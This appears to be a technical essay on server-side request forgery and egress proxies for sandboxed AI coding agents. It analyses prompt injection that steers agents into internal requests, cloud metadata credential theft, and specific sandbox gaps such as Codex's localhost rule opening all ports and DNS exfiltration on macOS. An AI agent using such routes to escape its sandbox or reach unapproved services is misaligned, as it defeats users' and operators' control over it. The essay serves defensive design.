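In server-side request forgery (SSRF), someone gets a program to send a request from its own place on the network to a destination that person could not or should not reach. Suppose a website lets visitors import a profile picture from a web address, and a visitor enters the address of the company's internal administration page. The visitor cannot open that page directly, but the web server is inside the company's network, so it can fetch the page and may return the contents to the visitor.

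*CWE-918*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines SSRF as a failure to ensure that a request goes to the "expected destination". MITRE, a non-profit organisation, classes SSRF as a form of the confused deputy, a broader weakness in which a program uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write in that directory.

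According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and could not indicate which one it was using. Checking the filename would not have solved this, because a rule against writing to the billing file would have left other sensitive files open, and a rule against writing to the whole directory would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to write there.

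An egress proxy is in much the same position as the compiler:

| | Hardy's compiler | An egress proxy on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the request | A user of the shared computer | A sandboxed command |
| What the requester supplies | A filename | A hostname or address, and a port |
| What the requester may use | The user's own files | The destinations the user has allowed |
| What the program itself can use | Its own directory as well | Everything the laptop can reach |
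| Possible damage | Lost billing records | An internal service that the command reads or changes |

The destination service also has no way to distinguish a request forwarded by the proxy from one made by any other local program. For example, Redis, a popular in-memory database, has a "protected mode" that accepts only connections from the same machine when no password is set. The proxy runs on that machine, so Redis would accept its connections. MITRE's *CWE-441* describes the general problem of forwarded requests appearing to come from the intermediary, which can defeat firewalls and other access controls.

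Some developers of agent proxies use Hardy's term, "confused deputy". A comment in the source code of Agent Assembly's *aa-proxy* warns that, without a filter, an agent could use the proxy to reach services on the host, private networks and, "most dangerously", the cloud metadata address.

A proxy may also hold credentials. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* (simedw, 2026) describes a setup in which the sandbox holds only placeholder API keys, and the proxy replaces them with real ones in outgoing requests. Commands in the sandbox can't steal the real keys because they never receive them. But the proxy now acts with the company's credentials as well as its network access, so a mistake about the destination could do more harm.

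### How an agent differs from an outside attacker

An outsider who exploits server-side request forgery (SSRF) in a picture importer controls one web address and may see only part of the reply. A sandboxed command already runs on the user's machine. Once a proxy opens a CONNECT or SOCKS5 connection for it, the command can send any bytes, read the whole reply, retry thousands of times and use protocols other than HTTP. SSRF defences that rely on the attacker's limited control, such as requiring an unusual header, are therefore weaker against an agent.

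The proxy is meant to forward requests, and this becomes a weakness only when the requester lacks access that the proxy has. The sandbox creates that difference in access, which makes the proxy a deputy. Without a sandbox, the command could connect to the database directly and would gain nothing by going through the proxy. A command can also connect directly when a Codex user turns on network access without the proxy. Strictly speaking, this isn't SSRF, because no program is acting as a deputy, but the database is just as exposed.

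The language model is often a second deputy. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because it processes instructions and data as one stream of text. A hostile web page can therefore lead the model to run a command that requests an internal address through the proxy. David C doubts that anyone can fully prevent the model from being misled and recommends non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do. A fixed rule in the proxy is one such safeguard, because text on a web page can't change how the proxy classifies 10.0.0.5.

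Hardy preferred a different remedy, the capability, which is a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents. A sandbox could give a command an open connection to one database, so the command would not need to name a destination for the proxy to check. Current egress proxies mostly use rules based on names and addresses instead, and these rules tend to grow. Hardy's rules for opening a file also grew, and the last version needed fourteen logical operators.

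### The argument in four premises

The case for a default block has four premises:

1. A sandboxed command may make a request that the user did not want, because someone steered the model, a package contained hostile code or the model made a mistake.
2. Many local services trust any caller that can reach them.
3. The command, or a proxy acting for it, can reach them.
4. Rules about public hostnames do not show which local services the user meant to open.

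Local destinations therefore need a separate rule that blocks them until the user makes an exception. The case for this rule is practical and depends on the setup. For example, if the sandbox has no network access, the command cannot reach local services anyway, so the rule adds nothing.

### Requests that the user did not want

Prompt injection is the best-documented way to steer an agent's requests. The IETF draft *draft-mohiuddin-mcp-security-considerations-00* (2026) covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. MCP servers are programs that provide these tools, such as one for fetching web pages. The draft notes that the model chooses the parameters of each tool call, so anyone who can influence what the model reads can also influence the parameters. It requires servers to treat all parameters as untrusted. The draft is an individual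 proposal with no standing as an internet standard, but its reasoning applies equally to commands an agent types into a terminal.

MITRE's SSRF cases include a real example from a framework for building applications on language models, where an attacker could use prompt injection to make the service retrieve data from any address.

An agent can do damage by accident, without any attacker. If it mistakenly runs a script against a shared team database at 10.0.0.5, the damage extends well beyond the developer's laptop. OpenAI cites both accidental access and DNS rebinding, a trick that changes the address behind a hostname after a check, as reasons for the block in Codex.

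Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how often coding agents make unwanted requests to local services. Blocking local access by default makes sense even if the rate is low, because an agent may run hundreds of commands in a day and a single request can delete a database.

### Services that trust any caller

Developers often leave authentication off services that only insiders should be able to reach. *Server Side Request Forgery* (2017), by the web security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of internal databases with web interfaces. PostgreSQL also has a `trust` option that lets callers from listed addresses connect without a password, and developers commonly use it for 127.0.0.1.

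Debugging tools can be more dangerous than databases. The inspector in Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, normally listens on port 9229 of the loopback address. Anyone who can connect to it can run code inside the program being debugged. Chrome's remote debugging port gives similar control over a browser, including the websites where the user is logged in. Both are off until a developer starts them, but developers do so while working on code, which is also when an agent is likely to be running.

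AI coding tools have added services of this kind. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, used to automatically start an HTTP server that required no authentication. The flaw is recorded in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. According to its entry, *CVE-2026-22812 Detail*, any program on the same machine could use the server to run shell commands with the user's rights, and so could any website the user visited, because the server's browser rules were too permissive.

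OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026), published on 12 January, rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale. Version 1.0.216 fixed it. Endor Labs' *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* reproduces the advisory, which says that someone reported the problem by email on 17 November 2025 and received no reply.

An open local port can let code inside a sandbox bypass the sandbox's other restrictions. For example, a developer might have run an old version of OpenCode alongside a different, sandboxed agent. If the sandbox allowed connections to the laptop's loopback, a hostile package inside it could have used OpenCode to run a command outside the sandbox. The sandbox's file restrictions would not have applied to that command, because OpenCode ran with the user's full rights.

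Maintainers do not always regard this as a fault. The security company OX Security reported a vulnerability to the developers of Archon OS, another AI coding tool, in November and December 2025. According to OX Security's *MCP Security Alert*, the developers replied, "This is meant to just be a local app right now". The maintainers of kubectl-mcp-server did fix the problem OX reported, and confirmed the fix in January 2026, eleven weeks after the first contact.

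Cloud metadata services are the most valuable target. A program on a rented virtual machine often needs credentials to use other cloud services, such as file storage. Copying a permanent password onto every machine is risky, so the metadata service supplies temporary credentials for a "role" that the customer has assigned to the machine. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* (2019) explains that only software running on the machine can reach the service's link-local address. In the original version, known as IMDSv1, any program that could send the service a request could get the credentials.

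### Capital One and the trusted relay

The best-known misuse of a metadata service is the 2019 theft of data from Capital One, an American bank that kept its systems on AWS. The intruder took the personal information of more than 100 million people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency*.

Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) relied on a source with direct knowledge of the investigation and described the breach in these steps:

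1. Capital One ran a web application firewall, a program that filters requests on their way to a website. Someone had configured it wrongly.
2. The intruder got the firewall to relay requests to the metadata service, which the intruder could not reach from outside.
3. The metadata service returned temporary credentials for the firewall's role.
4. That role had permission to list and read files in the bank's storage, which a firewall shouldn't need.

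The public record is less complete than this account suggests. The part of the FBI's complaint that the Cloud Security Alliance quotes describes a command that obtained the credentials of an account ending in "WAF-Role", but does not explain how. The Alliance assumed in its reconstruction that the intruder had taken over a server. However, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, also identifies the technique as SSRF, which has become the standard explanation.

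Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren accused Amazon of selling a service it knew to be vulnerable. Amazon told Krebs on Security that the misconfigured firewall caused the breach, not the metadata service. By Krebs's account, the breach required both, as well as the role's excessive permissions. If the firewall had refused to contact 169.254.169.254, the intruder would not have obtained the credentials this way, even with the other two faults present. An egress proxy can block requests to that address even when its operator does not know what the machine's role permits.

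Companies that host AI services have since made related mistakes. Jacob Krut, an engineer at Open Security, found one in ChatGPT's custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users adapt for a particular purpose. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*, the weakness was in "Actions", the feature that connects a custom GPT to outside services. Krut used it to obtain an access token from the metadata service of OpenAI's Azure machines. SecurityWeek also reported that OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly patched it. Underhill (2025), in *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions*, traces the problem to how the feature handled redirects and headers.

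Microsoft fixed an SSRF flaw in its Azure OpenAI service in 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-45499* (2026) lists a severity of 9.9 out of 10. An attacker needed only an authorised account with low privileges. The score reflects damage beyond the vulnerable component, which is typical of a confused deputy. STAR Labs listed no known exploits in July.

MITRE records that in April 2026 attackers used a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models, to scan for open ports. The flaw was in a function that loaded images from web addresses.

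These flaws were all in servers, and none involved the egress proxy of a coding agent on a laptop. They are good evidence that a trusted program can expose internal services, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens on developers' machines, where there is usually no metadata service and the likely targets are databases, development tools and the office network.

### Why hostname rules are not enough

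If the user's allowlist contains only `pypi.org`, a request for `localhost` or 10.0.0.5 matches no rule and fails. A separate block on local destinations therefore adds only a little when the allowlist is a short list of exact names on well-run public sites. It mainly protects against a wrong or hostile DNS answer.

Most developers need more than that. One might allow `*.example.com` because the company's documentation is on several subdomains. The pattern also matches `payroll.example.com`, which may resolve to a server at 10.0.0.5. Another might allow every domain with `*` so the agent can search the web. OpenAI describes that rule as a way to allow public network access, but the pattern itself doesn't exclude private servers. Blocking local destinations limits the rule to public access, as intended.

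According to the source code of Agent Assembly's proxy, "a hostname-only allowlist cannot stop" connections to a local address through an allowed hostname. The proxy therefore checks addresses in the request itself and every address that a hostname resolves to, just before it connects.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), published on 27 August by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in an MCP server tool called `get-html-skeleton`, which fetches a web page and returns its structure. The tool checked that a URL began with `http` or `https` and had the correct form, but it did not check the hostname or the IP address behind it. It therefore accepted loopback, link-local and private destinations. INCIBE rates the severity as high.

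A flaw in LibreChat, an open-source chat program similar to ChatGPT, shows why local destinations should be blocked by default. Users can give LibreChat's agents "actions" that contact other services. GCVE's *CVE-2025-66201* (2025), a public vulnerability database entry from 29 November, describes how a logged-in user could make the server contact addresses that only it could reach, including metadata services. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-48355* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 8.6. LibreChat's developers patched it in version 0.8.1-rc2.

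NVD's *CVE-2025-69222 Detail* reports another SSRF weakness in the same version. The developers had fixed one fault, but by default LibreChat still did not restrict which services an action could contact, so agents could reach its internal components.

MITRE recommends an allowlist when a program needs only known destinations. For a program that needs to reach arbitrary ones, it suggests a denylist that includes private networks. It rates denylists as only moderately effective because attackers often find ways around them, but says one may be the strongest option available. Codex uses both kinds of list. A block on local destinations should therefore supplement a short allowlist where the work permits one.

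Other kinds of relay blocked loopback by default before coding agents existed. Coturn, a server that relays voice and video calls between people whose networks prevent a direct connection, refuses to relay data to its own loopback unless the administrator permits it. However, its list of blocked addresses was initially incomplete. Before version 4.5.2, callers could get around the refusal with 0.0.0.0 or certain IPv6 addresses, according to an advisory in the GCVE database.

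A sandbox can also apply the default without examining hostnames. Jailoc, a tool from the Czech internet company Seznam, runs OpenCode in a container and filters the container's network packets. Seznam's *Network Isolation* explains that the agent can reach the whole public internet but not the private, link-local and shared carrier ranges, because "they're where internal services live".

Jailoc makes one permanent exception for the host's gateway, the address that a container's outgoing traffic passes through, because DNS and Docker's own networking need it. This exception may be too wide, because a container can sometimes use the gateway address to reach services on the host, as simedw warns. Simedw's own rules let the sandbox contact only the proxy's port on the host. Jailoc's users should check which of their services listen on the gateway address or on all addresses.

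Few users could write such rules themselves, because they would need to list every service on their laptop and office network. Wrongly refusing a request is also less harmful than wrongly allowing one. After a wrong refusal, the command fails and the developer can add an exception, but the developer may learn of a wrongly allowed request only after the data has leaked.

### Authentication on local services

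Some security engineers might argue that a service is badly designed if it accepts commands from anyone on the machine, and that the sandbox should not have to compensate. Local services can authenticate their callers. For example, Seznam's jailoc gives the agent a separate Docker daemon that accepts only clients with the right certificate, even though the daemon is reachable only on a container network.

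But the person who runs the agent usually did not write the other software on the machine. Eight weeks passed between the first report about OpenCode and the public advisory, and during that time a user could do little except notice the open port and stop the program. Archon's developers did not accept that there was a problem. A default block protects the user while such flaws remain unfixed.

Authentication also works less well when the agent can read the password. Projects often keep database passwords in a file called `.env`, and a test suite may need that file to run. A hostile package could then read the password and log in, and an agent that had mistaken one database for another could do the same.

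Authentication and a default block therefore protect against different failures. A developer who has to open a local database to an agent should still give the agent an account with limited rights, because the block no longer applies to that database.

### The user's authority

A different objection is that the agent works for the user. The user may open the database, so why shouldn't the agent?

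Hardy's distinction between two sources of authority applies to sandboxed agents. A developer who asks an agent to fix a date format gives it authority over some source files. The laptop's access to the payroll system comes from the developer's job, not from the request. If every task carried all of the user's authority, there would be no reason to have a sandbox, and file restrictions would be as unjustified as network ones.

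Under a stricter principle, which David C cites from an online discussion, a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. An agent that read a stranger's web page would then have no more access to the user's database than the stranger has. Few developers could work that way, since agents constantly read public documentation and then run tests against private systems. Blocking local destinations by default, with exceptions, is a rougher compromise that leaves the decision about each service to the user, who knows what the task requires.

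The objection is stronger when the user has already given the agent wide access in another way. If a sandboxed command can read a file of permanent cloud credentials and upload data to an allowed site, blocking it from getting temporary credentials from a metadata service achieves little. The user should restrict access to the file first. Similarly, a developer who approves a command to run outside the sandbox has deliberately given it the same network access they have.

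### Reading without a way out

The view that local access is harmless if the allowlist is short depends on a command having nowhere to send what it reads from a local service.

Many local services do more than return data. OWASP's definition of SSRF covers requests that update internal resources as well as those that read them. A command that deletes records, changes a router's settings or makes OpenCode run a program does its damage without sending anything to the internet. Even a request that appears only to read data can have side effects, because some internal tools restart a job or clear a cache when someone opens a particular address.

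Data can also leave by routes that are easy to overlook. When an agent runs a command, the output normally becomes part of what the model reads. If the model runs on a provider's servers, a password in that output has already left the laptop. The agent may later copy the password into a log, a code comment or a bug report. As simedw concedes, data can still leave through the destinations on the allowlist.

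The objection holds in some cases. Giving an agent access to a local copy of public documentation, and nothing else, carries very little risk. A user can recognise such a case and make an exception for it, but a proxy that checks only an address and a port cannot distinguish it from riskier ones.

### Hardening the metadata service

Later in 2019, AWS responded to SSRF attacks by introducing version 2 of the metadata service, known as IMDSv2. Under IMDSv2, a program must begin a session with an HTTP PUT request, a type that normally uploads data. The service replies with a secret token that the program must include in every later request. Sessions last up to six hours. If this stopped credential theft altogether, a proxy would have less reason to block the metadata address.

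The new version has four protections, each for a particular kind of misconfigured or vulnerable program. Most of them do not help when a sandboxed command uses an egress proxy on the same cloud machine:

| Protection in IMDSv2 | What AWS designed it to stop | Effect on a command that uses the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A PUT request to start each session | Firewalls that relay only common types of request | None if the proxy opens a tunnel, because the command can send any request through it |
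| A secret token in later requests | Attackers who cannot control the request's type and headers | None, because the command can read the token and send it back |
| No token for requests with an `X-Forwarded-For` header, which many proxies add | Proxies that pass outside requests to internal services | None unless the egress proxy adds the header, which it normally cannot do inside a tunnel |
| A hop limit of 1, so that the reply with the token cannot pass through another machine | Cloud machines that mistakenly act as routers | None, because the reply reaches the proxy on the same machine and the proxy relays the contents |

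The hop limit can help if a command bypasses the proxy. A container with its own network namespace is usually one hop from its host, so a reply with a limit of 1 expires before reaching the container. Administrators sometimes raise the limit to 2 so that programs in containers can receive credentials, but this also lets a sandboxed agent in such a container receive them.

AWS says that IMDSv2 protects against the "vast majority" of SSRF vulnerabilities, based on its own analysis of real cases. A blog post at dotat.at disputes part of this claim, arguing that proxies and firewalls generally forward every type of request, including PUT, so the same misconfiguration can expose IMDSv2 too. This criticism is largely right for egress proxies. IMDSv2 is meant to distinguish software on the machine from outsiders who get the machine to send requests for them, so it isn't designed to stop a sandboxed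 agent, which runs on the machine.

Azure's metadata service uses a simpler protection, requiring a fixed header in every request. This did not prevent the ChatGPT flaw. BeyondMachines' *SSRF vulnerability in ChatGPT custom GPTs actions exposes Azure cloud infrastructure* explains that the Actions feature let users add their own headers, so Krut could supply the required one. A sandboxed command can also add the header with any HTTP client.

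IMDSv2 is still useful against weaker attacks. In January 2026, researchers disclosed an SSRF flaw in the MCP server for MarkItDown, a Microsoft document converter. According to Bishop Fox, a security company, the server accepted any address, including internal ones. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* reports that an attacker could obtain AWS credentials when the server ran on a machine with IMDSv1. A tool that only fetches the address it receives cannot complete the session steps that IMDSv2 requires.

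That benefit depends on turning version 1 off. When AWS launched IMDSv2, both versions were on by default, and the security blogger christophetd stresses that version 2 protects against SSRF only "when enforced". AWS announced in 2023 that new virtual machine types would support only version 2, but InfoQ (2023) noted that customers could still enable version 1 on them.

People who run agents on cloud machines have two more dependable options. AWS lets customers disable the metadata service completely, which is better if nothing on the machine needs it. Otherwise, they can give the machine a role with very few permissions, so that stolen credentials are of little use. Either measure would have prevented most of the loss at Capital One, but neither protects a database on port 5432 or a debugging tool on port 9229.

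## Narrow exceptions and broad opt-ins

Some tasks need a local service that is blocked by default, such as a web API running on the developer's laptop. The developer can write a local exception, which opens only one named local destination, or choose a broad opt-in, which unblocks whole classes of local destinations. Many rules fall between the two, so it helps to check which destinations each one opens.

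Suppose a test script uses curl to request data from an API on port 3000 of the laptop, which also runs a database on port 5432. The narrowest rule that would work fixes six things:

| Condition | Narrowest useful value | What opens up without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname | `localhost` | Other names, including those of internal servers |
| Address | 127.0.0.1 | Any address that the name resolves to |
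| Port | 3000 | The laptop's other services, such as the database |
| Protocol | HTTP | Raw connections that can carry anything |
| Calling program | `curl` | Other programs in the sandbox, including a hostile package |
| Duration | One test run | Every later session |

A local exception in Codex fixes only a hostname or an address. Other sandboxes can also fix the port or the program.

### How Codex recognises an exception

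OpenAI (2026) put the proxy's decision into one function, `host_blocked`, which works in this order:

1. It converts the requested name to a standard form and removes any port.
2. If a deny rule matches, it refuses the request.
3. If `allow_local_binding` is off, it checks for local destinations. A request for `localhost` or a non-public IP address needs an allow rule for exactly that name or address. For any other hostname, the function looks up the addresses and refuses the request if any of them is non-public.
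4. If no allow rule matches, it refuses the request. Otherwise the proxy may connect.

This code dates from early 2026. OpenAI's current documentation describes the same rules, except that Codex now also blocks a hostname when its lookup fails.

The exception in step 3 requires an exact text match. The code skips any allow rule that contains `*` or `?`, so neither `*` nor `10.0.0.*` opens a local address. It doesn't support address ranges either, so a developer whose task needs twenty servers in 10.0.0.0/24 has to write twenty rules or turn on the broad setting.

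`localhost` and 127.0.0.1 also need separate rules, even though `localhost` usually resolves to 127.0.0.1. The program's settings can affect which one it sends to the proxy. OpenAI's README for the proxy recommends a SOCKS address that begins with `socks5h`, which makes a program send the hostname. With plain `socks5`, many programs look up the name themselves and send 127.0.0.1, so a rule for `localhost` would not match. OpenAI's sample configuration avoids this by listing `localhost`, 127.0.0.1 and ::1.

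An exception for a private address such as 10.0.0.5 can also fail because Codex's `NO_PROXY` list makes recent versions of curl contact the address directly. The sandbox then blocks the connection before the proxy can apply the exception. The developer may conclude that the exception is broken and turn on the broad setting, but that doesn't change how curl chooses its route. Running `curl --noproxy ''` makes curl ignore the list and use the proxy.

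Codex lets the user make an exception for any non-public address, including the cloud metadata service at 169.254.169.254. The sandboxing tool nono has a proxy that always blocks metadata services, whatever the allowlist contains, according to its source file *net_filter.rs*. Nono's rule is safer for a coding agent, which rarely needs the machine's own cloud credentials. It would hinder an agent that deploys software from a cloud machine, although the operator could give that agent a separate account with fewer rights.

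### Approvals do not open local destinations

When the proxy blocks a request only because it isn't on the allowlist, Codex can ask the user to approve it or use an earlier approval. In an example from OpenAI's README, a user has approved `curl *` for a session, and a policy hook (code that can revise the proxy's decision) may then allow network requests from curl.

The hook can override only the refusal in step 4, which Codex records as `not_allowed`. It cannot override a deny rule or a local refusal, which Codex records as `not_allowed_local`. Even after approving `curl *`, the user would have to edit the configuration before curl could reach `localhost` through the proxy.

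This makes it harder for users to expose a local service to the agent by clicking through prompts without reading them. However, a command the user approves to run outside the sandbox can still reach every local service.

Approvals for public sites are narrower than configured rules in one respect. In February 2026, OpenAI changed them to cover a particular host, protocol and port, and three days later it let users save them for later sessions. Saved approvals cannot contain `*`. However, a function added to the proxy in the second change puts the hostname on the allowlist without a protocol or port, so a saved approval may open every port on that host. Deny rules always take precedence when Codex checks a request, but the same function deletes any deny rule for exactly that hostname unless a company policy prevents the change.

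An administrator can also cancel a developer's exceptions by setting `managed_allowed_domains_only`. Codex then ignores the allow rules in the developer's own configuration, including any rule for `localhost`.

### A localhost rule opens every port

A developer who wants to allow only the API might write a rule for `localhost:3000`. According to Codex's documentation, it strips "simple ports" from host patterns. In the code republished by Zerobox, if a pattern contains exactly one colon, the function removes the colon and everything after it without warning, so `localhost:3000` becomes `localhost`. The accompanying tests confirm that `example.com:1234` becomes `example.com`.

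The port doesn't affect the later decision either, because `host_blocked` uses it only for the DNS lookup. In these versions, a `localhost` rule therefore opens all 65,535 ports, even if the rule includes a port number. The test script can reach its API on port 3000, but a hostile package in the same sandbox can also reach the database on port 5432 or a debugger on port 9229.

A `localhost` exception can also expose services the developer has forgotten about. In February 2026, according to OpenAI, the proxy itself had an administration interface on loopback port 8080, which a `localhost` exception also covered. The later README no longer lists this interface. Many developers also run a VPN client or an SSH tunnel that listens on a local port and forwards traffic elsewhere. A command that reaches such a program through the exception may be able to contact public sites that Codex's allowlist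 excludes.

The exception covers ordinary web requests, CONNECT tunnels and SOCKS5, which in Codex also carries UDP by default. The proxy's "limited" mode accepts only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web requests meant for reading, and refuses SOCKS5. In that mode, the script could still read from the API, but a package could not open a raw connection to the database. OpenAI's README contradicts itself on whether limited mode blocks CONNECT tunnels, though the tests in Zerobox's copy show that CONNECT is not among the accepted methods. The mode also applies to every destination, so the agent could not upload anything to a public site through the proxy.

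Developers who need to open a single port can put a small forwarding program in front of it, but this does not help while the `localhost` rule still covers the original port. Running the API in a separate virtual machine works better, because the rule can then cover that machine's address, where none of the laptop's own services run.

### What `allow_local_binding = true` changes

OpenAI describes its broad setting differently in two guides. In the guide to approvals and security, it advises turning the setting on only for "wider local/private reach". In the guide to permission profiles, it advises doing so only when commands must reach allowlisted hostnames that resolve to local or private addresses. The first description suggests that the setting opens the whole private network, while the second suggests that it opens only those hostnames.

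They are consistent in the code, where turning on the setting skips only step 3. Deny rules still take precedence, and a request still needs a matching allow rule. If the allowlist contains a few exact names, the setting mainly lets those names resolve to internal addresses. Adding `*` to the list opens every local destination, because `*` matches them all.

The table shows how the proxy treats four requests under four configurations. The setting is off in the first two and on in the last two. The public site, `example.com`, resolves only to public addresses.

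| Request | Allow `*`; setting off | Allow `*` and `localhost`; setting off | Allow `example.com` and `localhost`; setting on | Allow `*`; setting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `localhost` | Refused as local | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 127.0.0.1 | Refused as local | Refused as local | Refused, no allow rule | Allowed |
| 10.0.0.5 | Refused as local | Refused as local | Refused, no allow rule | Allowed |
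| `example.com` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The second configuration suits an agent that needs the public web and one service on the laptop. The third gives the same four results but behaves differently when a hostname resolves to an internal address. If someone changed the DNS records for `example.com` to point to 10.0.0.5, the second configuration would refuse the request and the third would allow it. The third configuration's setting removes the address check for every name on the allowlist, including public sites that the developer never meant to treat as internal.

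OpenAI's examples have made the setting look more necessary than it is. In February, OpenAI (2026) published a sample configuration that turned it on alongside exact rules for `localhost`, 127.0.0.1 and ::1, although those rules work without it. A later version turns it off. The current guide to permission profiles still illustrates the setting with a rule for `localhost`, which also works without it. Someone who copies that example loses the address check without gaining anything through the proxy.

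The setting also changes which requests Codex can ask about. With the check on, Codex refuses a request for 127.0.0.1 as local unless the address has its own rule, and no approval can override the refusal. With the check off, the same request is blocked only because it isn't on the allowlist, so Codex should be able to ask the user about that host, protocol and port. A developer who wants to approve one local port at a time would therefore have to turn on the broad setting first. That could be reasonable with a short allowlist of exact names, but with `*` the request would match immediately and Codex would not ask.

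OpenAI has been cautious about `*`. It removed a form of the pattern introduced for testing, and an earlier version of the proxy then rejected `*`. The current version accepts it in allow rules but not in deny rules.

OpenAI's *Add danger-full-access denylist-only network mode* describes an experimental mode for companies whose developers run Codex with full access. Its proxy starts with `*` on the allowlist, local access open and all Unix sockets allowed, and enforces only the company's deny rules. OpenAI warns that these rules are "best effort only" because the model could get around them through an allowed socket or another local route. An ordinary session that combines `*` with `allow_local_binding` has the same weakness. A deny rule for a public site stops requests that name the site, but not a request to a local program that forwards traffic there.

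### Side effects on macOS

The decision table covers only requests that go through the proxy. On a Mac, `allow_local_binding` also permits direct connections to loopback, which aren't checked against the allowlist. In the third configuration, the proxy refuses requests for 127.0.0.1, but a command can still connect to that address directly. A Mac user who turns on the setting to reach one internal website therefore also gives sandboxed commands access to every service on the laptop.

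The setting has another side effect, this one beyond the local network. When it is on, OpenAI's *fix* (2026) for DNS tools, published on 10 April as pull request 17370, lets sandboxed commands send traffic directly to port 53 on remote machines. OpenAI does not mention in its notes that this traffic is restricted to the company's own DNS servers.

This gives a hostile command a way to send data out. It can encode part of a stolen key in a hostname under the attacker's domain and look it up through any DNS server. The query then reaches the attacker's server. A modern SSH key file of about 400 bytes would fit in a few queries. The attacker could also run a different service on port 53, since a port rule does not check that the traffic is DNS. OpenAI is right that the change does not open "blanket outbound network access", but a developer is unlikely to expect a setting with "local" in its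 name to open any direct route to the internet.

Data could already leak through DNS before the macOS change. In the early 2026 code, the proxy looks up an unfamiliar hostname in step 3, before it checks the allowlist in step 4, so even a refused request can send a DNS query with data hidden in the hostname. The change adds a faster route that leaves no record in the proxy's log.

OpenAI could avoid the side effect by adding a separate DNS setting or allowing port 53 only on the DNS servers the Mac already uses. For now, Mac users who need one local service are better off with an exact rule for it, and those who need internal hostnames have to decide whether to accept the extra routes.

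### How much each rule opens

Each of the three private IPv4 ranges contains a power of two addresses. A range that fixes 8 of the 32 bits leaves 24 free, so 10.0.0.0/8 has 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The range 172.16.0.0/12 has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and 192.168.0.0/16 has 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Together they have 17,891,328. Multiplying by the number of ports gives the combinations that each kind of rule permits:

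| What the rule opens | Addresses | Ports on each | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One port at 127.0.0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 127.0.0.1 in Codex | 1 | 65,535 | 65,535 |
| All private IPv4 addresses, as with `*` and `allow_local_binding` | 17,891,328 | 65,535 | About 1.17 trillion |

The Codex setting is even broader than the last row shows, because it also lifts the check on loopback, link-local and the other address ranges in Codex's classifier.

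These figures count what an agent is permitted to reach, but nothing answers at most of those addresses and ports, so they don't measure danger. If a laptop has a dozen services listening, limiting a rule to one port removes eleven of them from reach. Opening a home network might add perhaps twenty devices, including a few printers and a router, while opening an office network might add thousands of machines. The developer can list the laptop's services with a single command and judge whether to open them, but usually has no such list for the office, so turning on the broad setting at work is a much bigger step than its single line of configuration suggests.

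### Rules that name a port or a program

Docker's older sandbox lets users write a rule for a single port, which Codex does not. An entry such as `localhost:3000` covers only that port, while an entry without a port number covers every port. When several rules match, the most specific one applies, so a user could block `localhost` and still allow `localhost:3000`.

Docker says that deny rules in the newer `sbx` tool override allow rules from any source, so the same pair of rules may not work there. An `sbx` user should instead use a preset that blocks unlisted destinations, allow only port 3000 on `localhost`, and add no deny rule for `localhost`.

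The newer tool also has a command for testing a rule before the agent starts. Docker notes that the test assumes port 443 if the user enters only a hostname, so testing port 3000 requires entering `localhost:3000`, not just `localhost`. Docker's rules apply to every sandbox on the machine unless the user names one with `--sandbox`, so an exception meant for one project can open the port to the others.

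A port rule still lets every program in the sandbox use the port. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, can limit access to specific programs. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices* explains that OpenShell's proxy refuses a connection unless a policy entry matches the host, the port and the program that opened it. To identify the program, the proxy uses the Linux kernel to find which file is running. It also checks the programs that started it and the name of any script. The proxy records a fingerprint of the file when the program first connects, and refuses the connection if the fingerprint later changes.

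If only curl had permission, a hostile package could not contact the API with its own code, but it could still run curl to make the request. The check is even weaker for Python or Node.js, where a test suite and a hostile library often run in the same process. Naming the program makes accidents less likely and some attacks harder, but the proxy cannot determine who decided to run it.

OpenShell is stricter than Codex about addresses. To allow access to a private server, the user adds an `allowed_ips` entry, which NVIDIA recommends limiting to one machine, as in 10.0.5.20/32. OpenShell still blocks loopback and link-local addresses, whatever the entry contains, so the test script could not reach an API that listens only on the laptop's 127.0.0.1. The developer would have to make the API listen on a private address, where other computers on the network might also be able to connect.

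OpenShell can also limit requests by type and path, so that an agent can read from an internal API but not change it. By default, it logs requests that break these rules but still forwards them. The user has to set `enforcement: enforce` to block them.

*harn-vm*, the runtime for the Harn programming language, has a simpler switch called `allow_loopback`, which opens loopback addresses and leaves private, link-local and metadata addresses blocked. Its tests confirm that 169.254.169.254 stays blocked when the switch is on. The switch opens every port, so it is a broad opt-in, but it covers only one machine.

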